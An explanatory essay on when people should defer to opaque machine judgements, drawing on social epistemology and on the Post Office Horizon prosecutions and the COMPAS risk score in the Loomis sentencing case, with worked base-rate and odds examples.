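# Epistemic authority and opaque machine decisions: who is trusted to judge truth and risk

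## What it means to defer to a judgement that cannot be inspected

A person or system has epistemic authority when others take its judgement as a reason to believe something because it is better placed to know. Most of what people believe about medicine, law or engineering rests on this kind of authority. A patient who accepts a diagnosis has rarely checked the reasoning behind it, and usually could not. The patient defers, adopting the doctor's judgement because it is the doctor's. Philosophers working in social epistemology, the study of how people depend on one another for knowledge, ask when such deference is rational and how far it should go.

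Computers now receive some of the same deference. Courts, hospitals, banks and welfare offices use programs that estimate the chance of a new offence, pick out suspicious scans or flag a claim as probable fraud, and many people ask chatbots factual questions. Often the program gives a verdict without reasons, or with reasons that the people concerned cannot check. Philosophers call this opacity. Someone then has to choose between the machine's verdict and the word of a defendant, a patient or a doctor, or their own judgement. The problem predates current AI. Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, wrote of "superior, non-human, epistemic authorities" in science, with computer simulations in mind.

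### What makes a source an authority

Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, uses the philosopher Christoph Jäger's definition of a recognised epistemic authority. A source is such an authority for a person, in a given domain, at a given time and for a given epistemic goal, if the person correctly believes that the source is able and prepared to help them reach that goal, and if the source has this ability because it is in a substantially better position than the person with respect to the goal. The goal may be true belief, knowledge or understanding.

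The words "truly believes" require both that S regards A as better placed and that A is better placed. Jäger (2024), in *False Authorities*, uses the title phrase for sources that meet only the first requirement. A machine can easily meet one requirement without the other. Cabitza (2026), in *Perceiving AI as an Epistemic Authority or Algority*, found that trust in automation was a primary factor in how users attribute authority to AI. That trust is an attitude of the user, and it may not match the program's accuracy.

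The word "substantially" in the definition rules out small margins. In Jäger's (2022) handbook chapter, *Epistemic Authority*, someone who is right 80% of the time is not normally an authority for someone who is right 78% of the time. Because the definition applies at a particular time, a person can also lose authority, as when a previously sensible doctor one day prescribes 4,000 pills a day. The definition is also comparative, so an authority need not be an expert. A grandmother can be an authority for her grandchild on how fish breathe without knowing much about fish biology.

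### Being believed, deciding and classifying

Epistemic authority is a claim on other people's beliefs. People who have it often also have the power to decide, and the two are easy to confuse. In Jäger's example, a town gives the head of its fire department command at a fire because she knows about fires. But the command does not pass to a bystander who knows more about the chemical that is burning. A firefighter can also follow an order while thinking it mistaken, whereas nobody can believe a source without trusting it to be right. Origgi (2015), in *What Is An Expert That A Person May Trust Her?*, argues for this reason that epistemic and political authority need different treatments.

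Another power is the authority to classify people into categories, such as "high risk", that others then act on. *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs* (Schliesser, 2026) describes the modern state as a body that certifies facts. A court settles which property deed is authoritative, and banks, buyers and tax offices then rely on that decision. A category attached to a person can work in much the same way, because the next official may act on the label without ever forming an opinion on whether it is correct. COMPAS, a risk score that American judges consult in sentencing, formally only informs a decision, but it also sorts defendants into groups.

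A good record of accuracy is a direct reason to believe a source. It is also some reason to let the source decide or classify, but those powers require accountability. An identifiable person or body must give reasons for a decision and bear the consequences if it was wrong, and the source's error rate does not determine who that is.

### The track-record argument

The most demanding account of deference about what to believe is preemption, the view that an authority's verdict should replace one's own reasons. Joseph Raz, a legal philosopher, developed the idea for political authority, and Linda Zagzebski applied it to belief. In her formulation, which Jäger quotes, the fact that an authority believes something "replaces my other reasons relevant to believing p", where p is the proposition at issue.

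The main argument for letting a source's judgement replace one's own assumes that the source is right more often than the person on some kind of yes-or-no question. When the two agree, it makes no difference whom the person follows. When they disagree, exactly one of them is wrong, and since the source makes fewer mistakes overall, it must be right in most of the disagreements. The person should therefore expect to lose accuracy whenever their own reasons lead them to reject the source's answer. Weighing the two judgements can at best match copying the source, and it will do worse if the person changes the source's answers without any sign of which ones are wrong. Raz concluded that a person reaches the authority's level "only by allowing the authority's judgment to preempt mine altogether".

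Some invented figures show how much there is in this. A machine is right 90% of the time and a person 70%. Their errors are independent, and yes and no are equally likely before anyone looks. Out of 100 questions, on average:

| | Person right | Person wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Machine right | 63 | 27 |
| Machine wrong | 7 | 3 |

The person and the machine disagree on 34 of the 100 questions, and the machine is right on 27 of those, or about 79%. A person who always follows the machine gets 90 answers right, compared with 80 for tossing a coin at each disagreement and 70 for always keeping their own view. The machine would still be right in most disagreements if their errors were not independent. If the two never erred on the same question, it would be right in 75% of disagreements, and if the person also erred wherever the machine did, it would be right in all of them. On accuracy alone,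 Raz's argument holds up.

Discarding one's own reasons works less well for setting confidence. A person who does so will hold the machine's answer with 90% confidence whether or not they had reached the same answer themselves. In the table, the machine's answer is right 79% of the time when the two disagree and 63/66, or about 95%, of the time when they agree. Jäger reports the philosopher Katherine Dormandy's more general point that an authority's belief together with an independent reason supports a claim better than the authority's belief alone. The difference disappears only if the person is guessing, because a view with 50% accuracy carries no information and the machine's answer then deserves 90% confidence either way. This fits the position of moderate critics, who accept preemption where the layperson is clueless and the authority is known to be highly reliable.

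### One fact the machine never received

Miscalibrated confidence might seem a small price. It becomes a large one when new evidence arrives.

Suppose the machine judges from electricity readings whether a house is occupied, and the person is a neighbour going by general impression. The machine's answer is "empty" and the neighbour disagrees. As before, the odds are 27 to 7 that the machine is right. Then the neighbour notices fresh footprints in the snow, leading to the front door. If such footprints are ten times as likely at an occupied house as at an empty one, and have no other connection with the meter or with the neighbour's first impression, the odds become 27 to 70. The probability that the machine is right falls from 79% to about 28%. Any fact that favours the neighbour's answer by more than 27 to 7, or roughly four to one, makes that answer the more likely one.

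The machine is as accurate in general as it was before, but the neighbour now has a way to tell this disagreement from the usual ones. The track-record argument assumed that the neighbour had no way to do this.

The neighbour should add the footprints to the machine's answer only if the machine had no data on them. If a camera at the gate had already supplied them, the answer would reflect them, and the neighbour would be wrong to count them again. The best defence of preemption starts from this point. Constantin and Grundmann's *Epistemic Authority* defends a limited version, on which an authority's belief gives the layperson reason to think that the belief came from a better evaluation of the layperson's own evidence. This reason is an undercutting defeater, meaning that it doesn't refute the evidence but leaves the layperson no longer justified in reasoning from it directly.

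An authority has often already considered the reasons a layperson would raise. A doctor, for example, has usually heard of the symptom that the patient found online. Jäger objects that nobody can assume this in general, and he illustrates the point with a story from the philosopher Józef Bocheński. As a trainee pilot, Bocheński carefully worked out a route at 9,500 feet. His instructor called it nonsense, told him to fly a different route at 5,500 feet, gave no reason and took off. Bocheński followed without knowing whether the instructor had considered the grounds for the higher route.

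Constantin and Grundmann reply that when a layperson's own method is as good as the authority's, the question has passed out of the authority's special domain, and the layperson may weigh the evidence. This would apply if an astronomer predicted that a comet would be visible to the naked eye, and the layperson plainly could not see it on a clear night. Jäger answers that the same would have to hold if the layperson did see the comet, so astronomers would lose their authority by being proved right. This objection seems fair. The footprints example raises a further difficulty, because someone whose general method is worse than the machine's, like the neighbour, can still judge a particular case better with one extra fact.

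### Further objections, and the total evidence view

Jennifer Lackey, another critic, objects that people raised among fanatics will choose fanatics as their authorities, and that preemption then requires them to discard the doubts that might have led them to leave. Jäger thinks his definition weakens this objection, because a fanatic is not in fact better placed to judge and so is not an authority. That is true, but it is little help to someone raised among fanatics, who cannot tell a fanatic from an authority.

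A person who defers may also stop basing a belief on the good reasons they had for it, which is a loss even if the belief stays true. A reliable source makes up for this loss if the person only wants the right answer, but not if they want to understand the answer or will have to defend it to someone else.

Lange argues that AI makes all these problems worse. Users who know a system's track record may assume that it has already taken their reasons into account. A human authority can reveal weakness by hesitating or botching an argument, but many AI systems show no such signs of failure. (This applies more to a system that outputs only a score than to a chatbot, whose answers may include hedges.) A doctor who replaces their own medical reasoning with an unexplained output loses their reasons for the decision and gets no new ones.

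Lange's alternative is a total evidence view. The system's output counts as one strong reason, and the user weighs it with the rest. The user withholds or revisits deference under any of four conditions:

1. The question lies outside the domain in which the system has proved itself.
2. There is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors.
3. A comparably reliable authority, human or artificial, disagrees.
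4. The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

Otherwise the user defers. The footprints fall under the fourth condition. The first condition matters because a machine with high average accuracy can still do badly on some kinds of question. A machine that is right 95% of the time on nine-tenths of its questions and 45% of the time on the remaining tenth is right 90% of the time overall, but the person with 70% accuracy should overrule it on that last tenth. The third condition matters because two equally accurate sources with independent errors cancel each other out when they disagree, so the user then relies on their own view.

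In this form, the view is closer to preemption than its name suggests. If none of the four conditions holds, the user simply defers, and Lange does not say how to set the weights when a condition applies only in part. The view is better read as a rule for identifying exceptions to deference. Defenders of preemption also want some exceptions. *Preemptive Authority* argues that a layperson who accepts preemption can still reject some, though not all, expert judgements that seem outrageous.

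To check the four conditions, a user needs to know where the system was tested, how it fails and which facts went into it. Lange concludes that few current AI systems easily qualify as authorities. They would have to show sustained accuracy, allow continuing checks and give users the means to notice when a condition for withholding deference applies. Narrow tools for reading medical images come closest to qualifying.

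### Where opacity comes from

Jenna Burrell's *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016) distinguishes three reasons why people may be unable to inspect a machine's decision. A company or government may keep the system secret. The people concerned may lack the technical skill to understand it. Or the system may be so complex, and work so differently from human reasoning, that even its makers cannot say why a given input led to a given output.

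The right remedy depends on why a system is opaque. If a scoring sheet with ten entries is opaque to a defendant only because its owner treats it as a trade secret, disclosure would quickly fix the problem. But publishing every number inside a large neural network would not make it any easier to understand. If the person affected lacks the skill to understand a system, an intermediary such as an expert witness can interpret it for them. An owner who defends secrecy by pointing to complexity, or vice versa, has not addressed the complaint.

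Humphreys gave the standard definition of the complexity problem. A process is opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not know all of its "epistemically relevant elements" at that time. It is *essentially* opaque if the person, given their nature, could not know them all. A simulation that runs through more steps than any human or group could check is essentially opaque. Because the definition makes opacity relative to a person, the same program can be clear to its engineer and opaque to the official who uses it.

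Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, finds the notion of a relevant element too vague. A calculation divided coarsely has only a few elements, which a scientist may well know, but if it is divided into single additions, it is doubtful that each one is relevant. Beisbart proposes instead that a method is opaque to the degree that humans find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise. This definition suits the problem of deference better, because a patient with a risk score has no use for every multiplication but does need to know which facts went in and which of them made the difference.

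Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are opaque on either account. Schliesser writes that neither users nor engineers can follow the steps to an output in real time, and that it is far from clear they could always do so afterwards. Aircraft carry recorders so that investigators can find the cause of a crash. Schliesser knows of no equivalent for language models, and without one it is harder to learn from their failures.

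### Whether machines face a double standard

People accept treatment from doctors even though human minds are opaque too. Ross (2022), in *AI and the expert*, sets out the dispute over whether critics of opaque AI ask more of machines than of people. Zerilli and colleagues hold that much proposed regulation demands more transparency from AI than is normal or necessary. Günther and Kasirzadeh reply that there may be a double standard, but that the higher demand on AI is appropriate.

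Ross thinks that both sides wrongly compare AI to ordinary people making ordinary decisions, who should be able to explain themselves to most others. Specialists cannot do that, because their reasoning depends on their training. A patient would need something like medical training for a doctor's reasoning to be fully transparent. Yet it is reasonable, and ethically responsible, for laypeople to defer to specialists when the stakes are high. On Ross's account, transparency is mostly a stand-in for trustworthiness, so opaque AI may be acceptable if people can establish trustworthiness by other means.

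The case for deferring to opaque machines is stronger if human experts are partly opaque to themselves. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) points to a long-standing gap between how well experts perform and how accurately they can explain what they do, especially where intuition plays a large part. Machines are also easier to test, since a tester can run one through ten thousand cases with known answers and then repeat the test, which would be impractical with a radiologist.

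But the comparison with experts is limited, because another surgeon can question a surgeon's reasoning even when the patient cannot follow it. Lange similarly argues that human authorities share a framework with others, which allows some reconstruction of their reasoning even when they give no specific justification. D. S. Battistoli, a reader of Schliesser's essay, observed that a ruler can send an auditor to find out why a bureaucracy acted as it did, but that no such auditor exists for a language model. Koskinen, a philosopher at the University of Helsinki, adds that trust between scientists is trust between agents who can take responsibility. An AI application is not such an agent, so scientists can only rely on it, and they do so blindly because it is opaque.

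Deference to experts is a good argument for tolerating opacity when laypeople lack the skill to understand a judgement. It is a weaker argument when the judgement is too complex for anyone to understand, because trust must then rest almost entirely on testing. It does not support secrecy, since few patients would accept a surgeon who refused to discuss an operation even with other surgeons.

### Authority without expertise

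In *Experts or Authorities?*, Ferrario, Termine and Facchini (2024) argue that AI systems cannot have genuine expertise, however accurate they are, because expertise requires a relation to understanding and intellectual abilities that these systems lack. They argue that a system and a human together can become both an expert and an authority if the human has successfully made the system part of their own thinking. *New Publication*, the University of Zurich's summary of the paper, says that AI alone can hold only "weak authority", and only in certain contexts.

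*The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* (Bell, 2026) reports that Rico Hauswald defines authority by its function. On his account, an authority is anything that indicates the truth strongly enough that one should adopt the belief it points to. It needs no beliefs or intentions, so an AI system can qualify. Bell objects that this reduces authority to reliability, since tree rings, which reliably indicate a tree's age, would also qualify. Bell prefers to keep the human concept of authority and reason about AI *as if* it were a human witness, checking each time whether the differences between the two matter to the question.

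In *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, Majszak and Sartori (2026) defend the analogy between AI and experts against a recent attack. They argue that the analogy was meant to show only that AI can be a source of authority and trust, not that it is an expert. They add that being a scientific instrument may be compatible with being an expert.

Hauswald's functional sense is enough for deciding what to believe. The neighbour with the footprints needed to know the machine's error rate and what it had measured, but didn't need to know whether it understood anything about houses. Understanding matters more when somebody demands an explanation for a wrong answer, because that requires finding a person who does understand.

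## The Post Office Horizon convictions and the presumption that computers work

Between 1999 and 2015, British courts convicted more than 900 local post office workers of theft, fraud or false accounting, based on figures from an accounting system called Horizon. Horizon had bugs that could make money appear to be missing when it was not. Fujitsu, which supplied the system, kept records of the bugs. The Post Office, which brought most of the prosecutions, had a contractual right to see those records, but the defendants never received them.

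### How a shortfall became a criminal charge

Subpostmasters run local branches, often inside their own shops. According to the Court of Appeal in *Hamilton & Others v Post Office Ltd* (2021), Horizon recorded each transaction at the counter and calculated how much cash and stock the branch should hold. The subpostmaster then counted what was there, and if the count came to less than Horizon's figure, the branch had a shortfall. At the end of each trading period, the subpostmaster had to declare a completed statement before the branch could move on to the next period.

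Horizon gave subpostmasters no way to dispute a figure. They could ring a helpline, but the Post Office treated a shortfall as an undisputed debt even when they challenged it. They could pay from savings, have the sum taken out of future income, or declare cash that was not in the branch. Declaring missing cash as present is false accounting, a crime, and many did it because they could not pay and feared losing the branch.

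The Post Office investigated and prosecuted these cases itself, although it was the supposed victim. Its investigators asked Tracy Felstead, "can you demonstrate how you did not steal the money?" She was 19 when a court sentenced her to six months' detention.

### The trial of Seema Misra

Seema Misra took over the Post Office branch in West Byfleet, Surrey, in June 2005. In January 2008 an audit found a shortfall of £74,609.84. She said staff had stolen from her and admitted entering false cash figures to hide the shortfall. She pleaded guilty to false accounting and denied theft.

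Horizon became an issue in Seema Misra's case the day before her theft trial was due to start in 2009, according to *R v Seema Misra Post Office Case Review Report*, which Clarke wrote for the Post Office in 2014. Misra read a magazine article about faults in the system and recognised errors that had happened to her. The judge postponed the trial, and the defence later engaged a computer expert, Professor Charles McLachlan.

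The defence first asked for all the branch's transactions over the two and a half years covered by the charge. Fujitsu held a record of every keystroke, but its contract limited how many requests the Post Office could make each year, and Post Office staff objected to the cost. Rob Wilson, a Post Office lawyer, eventually sent Misra's solicitor, Issy Hogg, a disc covering December 2006 to December 2007 (Wilson, 2010, *Letter from Rob Wilson to Issy Hogg*). In the same month, another Post Office lawyer asked Gareth Jenkins, a Fujitsu engineer, for the "shortest span" of logs that would "disprove or rebut" McLachlan's conclusions, as The Independent reported from the later public inquiry.

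In May 2010 McLachlan asked for material on the central Horizon system. He expected to need 42 hours to study the material, and the prosecutor refused the request. The prosecutor wrote in his record of the hearing that the judge thought this work would be a "complete waste of public money". The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry published the record as *Regina Misra attendance note for the case listed on 7/5/2010* (2010).

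The main dispute was about a known bug. At the Callendar Square branch in Falkirk, staff had moved cash from one stock unit (a separately accounted part of a branch, such as a till) to another. Horizon recorded the cash leaving the first unit but not arriving at the second, and the error grew when staff tried again. Misra had taken over West Byfleet, which also used several stock units, about nine months before Fujitsu corrected the fault in March 2006. Jenkins told McLachlan that any user would have seen the mismatch, and that a check of West Byfleet's event logs had found no sign of the bug.

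McLachlan wanted to check this for himself. According to the transcript of the Crown Court at Guildford's *Regina v Seema Misra* (2010), on the first day of the trial, 11 October, Jenkins showed him an extract from an event log that the defence had not known existed. Misra's barrister said that McLachlan asked what a failure would look like in the log, and that Jenkins had to telephone a colleague to find out. McLachlan also asked for the original report on the Callendar Square problem and for the reports behind Jenkins's opinion, and was told that none was available.

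The barrister asked the judge to stop the case. The judge refused, saying that the defence had "ample material" to test Horizon and that McLachlan could tell the jury about anything he lacked, which he did. By Clarke's account, McLachlan had seen no logs of defects or software changes and no tests of the screens that staff used, and he had not been able to run his own tests. Without these, an expert can say that a fault is possible but has no means of finding one.

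The prosecutor told the jury that Horizon was "robust" and that Misra would have noticed a real fault. Mason (2015), in a commentary on *Regina v Seema Misra*, objects that the prosecution gave no evidence that Horizon was robust and was wrong to claim that Misra would have noticed a fault. McLachlan told the court that the Callendar Square fault had been in the software since 1998 and that nobody had found it until that branch did.

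There was other evidence against Misra. She had blamed her staff before she blamed the computer, the false figures kept rising after March 2006, and her successor reported only minor glitches. Clarke concluded that the Post Office had handled disclosure properly and that McLachlan had set it the impossible task of disproving a string of hypotheses. He cited a 2004 House of Lords warning against defendants who make vague allegations and then demand documents in the hope that something turns up. That rule is sensible when the defendant can be specific, but Misra needed the records she was asking for in order to be specific.

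The jury found her guilty on 21 October 2010. She was pregnant when the judge later sentenced her to 15 months in prison. The day after the verdict, a senior Post Office lawyer wrote that he hoped the case would dissuade other defendants from "jumping on the Horizon bashing bandwagon". In 2023 the prosecuting barrister told the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry that he was extremely sorry for his "unwitting role" in an unfair trial.

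### Section 69 and its repeal

Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 barred a computer-produced document from a criminal trial unless the party relying on it showed that there were no reasonable grounds for thinking improper use had made it inaccurate, and that "at all material times the computer was operating properly". Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* quotes the wording.

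The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, recommended in 1997 that Parliament repeal section 69 without replacing it. It argued that most computer errors are either immediately obvious or result from incorrect data entry, which the section did nothing to prevent. It also thought that networks had made it impractical to certify every machine involved, and that people often need to rely on a printout from a computer they know nothing about. A minister gave Parliament a similar reason, citing "enormous advances in computer technology and networking", according to Hansard, the official record of debates.

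The Post Office had asked for the change. In *Evidence in Criminal Proceedings* (1995), a letter to the commission, it called section 69 "somewhat onerous from a prosecution viewpoint". It wanted courts to presume that the machine was in working order and to let the parties argue about how much weight the evidence deserved.

The Callendar Square fault, which went unidentified for years according to McLachlan's evidence, is a counterexample to the commission's claim about obvious errors. Christie argues in *The Law Commission and section 69* that the commission misunderstood or misrepresented its sources. Two of the three main experts the commission cited have confirmed that it misrepresented them.

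With section 69 gone, an older presumption about machines applied to computers. The usual wording, given in *Law relating to computer generated evidence* (de Silva, 2024), is that courts presume "mechanical instruments" were in order unless there is evidence to the contrary. The official notes to the *Youth Justice and Criminal Evidence Act 1999*, which repealed the section, add that if there is evidence that the computer may not have been working, the party relying on it must prove that it was.

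In principle, a defendant only has to raise a doubt about the computer before the prosecution must prove that it was working properly. But raising that doubt takes evidence, and in the Horizon cases most of it was in Fujitsu's error records. Marshall (2020), in *English law's evidential presumption that computer systems are reliable*, writes that the Post Office held back hundreds of thousands of these records until 2019, and that defendants had no other means of showing that Horizon was unreliable. Under section 69, the Post Office would at least have had to present evidence about Horizon's reliability first.

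### What the courts found in 2019 and 2021

The records came out because about 580 subpostmasters sued. According to Henderson Chambers' *High Court critical of approach to evidence in Post Office litigation* (2020), the Post Office argued in *Bates v Post Office* that Horizon was robust and that the shortfalls it showed were therefore real. Mr Justice Fraser found 25 bugs that could affect branch accounts, and evidence that 22 of them had lasting effects on those accounts. He held that the version in use until 2010 was "not remotely robust" and that its replacement, though slightly better, did not justify the confidence the Post Office expressed in it.

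He also found that Fujitsu staff could insert, change or delete transactions in a branch's accounts without the subpostmaster's knowledge. A transaction they inserted would look like the subpostmaster's own, so no one could tell from the accounts who had entered it.

Some of the evidence dated from Horizon's first years. In 2001 Royal Mail engineers visited a branch that had complained of phantom sales and saw the transactions themselves. The subpostmaster's word had counted for little (philosophers call the unfair discounting of a person's word testimonial injustice), and Fujitsu still blamed operator error after these independent witnesses had seen the problem.

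In 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 of the 42 convictions under appeal, including Misra's. It dismissed the other three because the prosecutions had not depended on Horizon's figures. In the 39 cases, it held that a fair trial had been impossible and that the prosecutions were an affront to the conscience of the court. The court said the Post Office had "effectively sought to reverse the burden of proof" by treating a shortfall reported by an unreliable system as a certain loss and leaving the accused to show otherwise.

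The judges had internal documents that Fraser had not seen. In July 2013 Clarke, the barrister who later reviewed Misra's case, had advised the Post Office that Jenkins knew of at least two bugs and had left them out of his witness statements. A few weeks later Clarke heard that someone had ordered staff to shred the minutes of a meeting about Horizon's faults, and he warned that such conduct could be a crime. The court also noted that, shortly before Misra's trial, the Post Office and Fujitsu had discussed another bug, which affected about 40 branches. That bug was in the newer version of Horizon, not the one at issue in her case, but the Post Office conceded that it should have told her lawyers.

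The Post Office meanwhile treated its convictions as evidence that Horizon worked. In January 2012 its board heard that the business had won every criminal prosecution that relied on the system's integrity. A track record justifies deference to a system only if someone has checked the system's answers against independent evidence, and these convictions depended on the answers themselves. Many of the defendants had also pleaded guilty, some on terms that stopped them from blaming Horizon. The Post Office charged Josephine Hamilton with theft although its own investigator had found no evidence of it, then dropped the charge on condition that she repaid £36,644 and did not blame the computer.

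An independent review could have provided the missing comparison. A Post Office manager considered one in 2010 and warned that any sign of doubt would force the organisation to stop all its prosecutions. The Post Office did not commission a review until several years later.

Horizon was ordinary software with no machine learning, so harm of this kind can occur without it. Horizon was opaque to subpostmasters mainly because two organisations kept its records from them. Judges and experts could understand the faults once they had the documents.

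### The base-rate error

Suppose Horizon had been much more reliable than it was. In this invented example, 10,000 branches use it. In one accounting period, theft causes a real shortfall in 20 of them and bugs cause a false shortfall in 50.

| | Horizon shows a shortfall | Horizon shows no shortfall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Money stolen | 20 | 0 |
| No money stolen | 50 | 9,930 |

Horizon is right in 9,950 branches out of 10,000, or 99.5%, and a witness could truthfully tell a jury so. But only the 70 branches with a shortfall are likely to lead to a prosecution, and a bug caused the shortfall in 50 of those, or 71%. The chance that an accused subpostmaster is guilty is therefore 20 in 70, or 29%, not 99.5%.

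The error is easy to make because theft is rare, so even a small rate of false alarms can produce more suspects than theft does. For 95% of the shortfalls to be thefts, Horizon's bugs could cause false shortfalls at only about one branch in 10,000.

Other evidence can change the odds. If investigators find unexplained money in a subpostmaster's bank account, and that is ten times as likely for a thief as for an innocent person, the odds of theft rise from 20:50 to 200:50, a probability of 80%. False entries in the accounts are much weaker evidence than they look, because an honest subpostmaster with a false shortfall had the same reason to make them as a thief, which was to get the branch into the next trading period. If both groups were equally likely to make false entries, the probability of theft stays at 29%. In the cases where the Court of Appeal quashed the convictions, there was no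 independent evidence that any money was missing.

Nobody knows the real proportions, and the example leaves out honest mistakes and thefts by other people, both of which would make the subpostmaster's guilt even less likely. Counsel for Misra and two others made much the same argument to the Court of Appeal without numbers. They argued that the Post Office had chosen people of good character, and that a faulty computer was a more obvious explanation than so many of them suddenly turning to crime.

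The presumption that computers work encourages this error. In the example, the computer was working properly at 99.5% of all branches, which makes the presumption seem safe, but at only 29% of the branches where someone might face trial.

### The 2024 Act and the reform of the presumption

Appeals were slow, and many people who had grounds to appeal never did. Parliament therefore passed the Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act 2024, which quashed convictions as a group in England, Wales and Northern Ireland. The Act covered theft, fraud, false accounting and similar offences, allegedly committed in post office work between 1996 and 2018 at branches that used Horizon. Scotland passed its own Act. Ministers accepted that the law would clear some people who had stolen, since nobody could now reliably tell them from the innocent.

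The Act did not cover prosecutions by the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), the benefits ministry, which brought about 100 against subpostmasters with the Post Office's support. Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (July 2026) reported that reviews of those cases were still running late.

The Act also did not change the presumption. In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) asked for views on changing it, with responses accepted until 15 April. The government that issued the call left office in 2026. The presumption is still the law, and no government response appears to have followed the call, which the official website still listed as closed in September 2026.

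The best argument for keeping some presumption is the number of cases. Mayer Brown's *Technology in disputes* (2025) notes that computer evidence now appears in everything from complex fraud to mass prosecutions for driving offences. If the prosecution had to call a software expert for every speeding ticket, the courts would be overwhelmed, and in nearly all those cases nobody doubts the device. A strict rule could also hurt defendants, because someone whose alibi depends on a phone company's records might be unable to prove that the company's computers were working.

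Bringing back section 69 might not have saved Misra either. The Post Office would have needed a witness to vouch for Horizon, and it had Jenkins, who ended most of his statements by saying that he fully believed the system would record data accurately. *The Law Commission presumption concerning the dependability of computer evidence* argues that neither section 69 nor the presumption reflects how software behaves. A program can work correctly for years and fail only on one unusual sequence of inputs, so there is often no simple answer to whether it was working. Probable Futures, an academic project that responded to the call for evidence, considers both rules outdated, partly because police and courts now use AI systems whose outputs are only probabilities.

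A better rule would let courts keep presuming in routine cases that a computer works, but require prosecutors to hand over the system's known error records whenever its output is the main evidence that a crime took place. The defendant would not have to identify a fault first. Prosecutors could comply easily in speed camera cases, since one set of records could serve every case involving the same model. The Post Office would have had to produce Fujitsu's error logs before Misra's trial, and McLachlan could have checked them for errors that might explain her losses.

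## COMPAS, a secret risk score used in sentencing

COMPAS estimates how likely an offender is to commit another crime. Its maker, Northpointe (now called equivant), kept its method secret. Wisconsin's highest court knew this and still let judges consider the results, whereas the courts that convicted subpostmasters did not know what was in Fujitsu's error records.

### The sentencing of Eric Loomis

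In early 2013 prosecutors in La Crosse, Wisconsin, charged Eric Loomis with five offences connected with a drive-by shooting. They said he had driven the car. Loomis said he had driven it only after the shooting, and he pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The prosecutors dropped the other three charges, but the plea deal still let the judge consider them at sentencing.

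A corrections officer then prepared a background report with a COMPAS assessment attached. According to the Wisconsin Supreme Court's decision in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the software uses the defendant's criminal file and an interview to produce three bars, on a scale of one to ten, showing the risk of reoffending before trial, in general and violently. Loomis was rated high risk on all three. The report included a caution that the scores were not meant to determine the severity of a sentence or whether an offender went to prison.

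The prosecutor still asked the judge to use the risk scores in sentencing. The judge told Loomis that he was "identified, through the COMPAS assessment, as an individual who is at high risk". He ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's record, his history under supervision and the risk scores. He sentenced Loomis to six years in prison followed by five under supervision.

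Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. His expert witness, David Thompson, testified that the judge could not know how COMPAS compared Loomis with other people, or even whether those people lived in Wisconsin, New York or California. The judge answered that he had used the score to corroborate his own findings and would have passed the same sentence without it.

### What the court allowed

On appeal, Loomis argued that the score had violated his right to due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair legal procedure. He objected that he could not check its accuracy because the method was a trade secret. He also objected that the score described a group of people like him, although the law entitled him to an individual sentence, and that it took his sex into account.

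The court rejected all three arguments in July 2016. Justice Ann Walsh Bradley reasoned that COMPAS used only public records and Loomis's own answers, so he could have corrected any wrong facts. She considered the sentence individualized because the judge had other information and was free to disagree with the score. She also wrote that including sex made the predictions more accurate, and that Loomis had not shown that the judge gave it any weight.

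The court's reasoning about groups was sound. A judge who expects a man with a long record to reoffend is also reasoning from what other such men have done, and there is no other way to predict. The court's answer on accuracy is much weaker, because checking the facts that go into a calculation is different from checking the calculation. Loomis's lawyer had already made this point in *Reply Brief of Defendant-Appellant* (Rosenberg, 2016), writing that defendants do not know how their answers lead to the scores. The officers who carried out the assessments did not know either. According to their manual, their training had not covered how the questions were weighted. A defendant who found a wrong entry could not have known how much it had changed his score, if at all.

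The court did set limits. Judges may not use the score to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and they must give other reasons that support the sentence. Every background report containing a COMPAS assessment must also carry a written advisement. The Harvard Law Review's *State v. Loomis*, a comment on the case, lists its five warnings:

1. The company treats its method as proprietary and does not disclose how it calculates the scores.
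2. The scores rely on group data and cannot identify a particular high-risk individual.
3. The tool relies on a national sample, and nobody has validated it for Wisconsin's population.
4. Studies have raised questions about whether it disproportionately rates minority offenders as higher risk.
5. Northpointe developed it to help the corrections department with decisions made after sentencing.

### Whether a warning can help a judge

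The Harvard Law Review comment predicts that the advisement will have little effect. The advisement does not indicate how strong the criticisms are, so a judge cannot tell how far to discount the score. Judges are also prone to anchoring, in which seeing a number pulls their own estimate towards it, even when they know the number is poor evidence.

Even a judge who could resist anchoring would need to know what information COMPAS had already taken into account. Suppose a judge reads the file and puts the chance of a new offence at 40%, which is odds of 2 to 3. COMPAS then gives a high score, and high scores are three times as common among people who reoffend as among people who do not. If the score comes from facts that the judge has not seen, the odds rise to 2 to 1, or 67%. If it comes entirely from the criminal record that the judge has just read and weighed correctly, the chance is still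 40%. This is the same problem as with the footprints and the gate camera, and none of the five warnings covers it.

Loomis's judge gave the criminal record and the risk score as separate reasons, although COMPAS uses the record to produce the score, so he may have counted the record twice. He also cited the seriousness of the crime, and was right to treat it separately. Rudin (2018) notes in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that COMPAS does not consider how serious the current crime is, and that many judges may not know this.

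The law professor Brandon Garrett observed that a judge who sees only the score understands the calculation no better than the defence does. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) argue in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* that if judges cannot put outside facts, such as a place on a new drug treatment programme, on the same scale as the score, they must either ignore the score or rely on it almost entirely.

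It is also unclear how a score can count without being decisive. To be of any use, a score must sometimes change a sentence, and when it tips a close case, it has decided that case. The law professor Christopher Slobogin, quoted in Urban Milwaukee's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor*, said that a high score will, other things being equal, make a minimum sentence much less likely. A judge can comply with the ruling by naming other reasons, which can usually be found in the file of someone with a high score.

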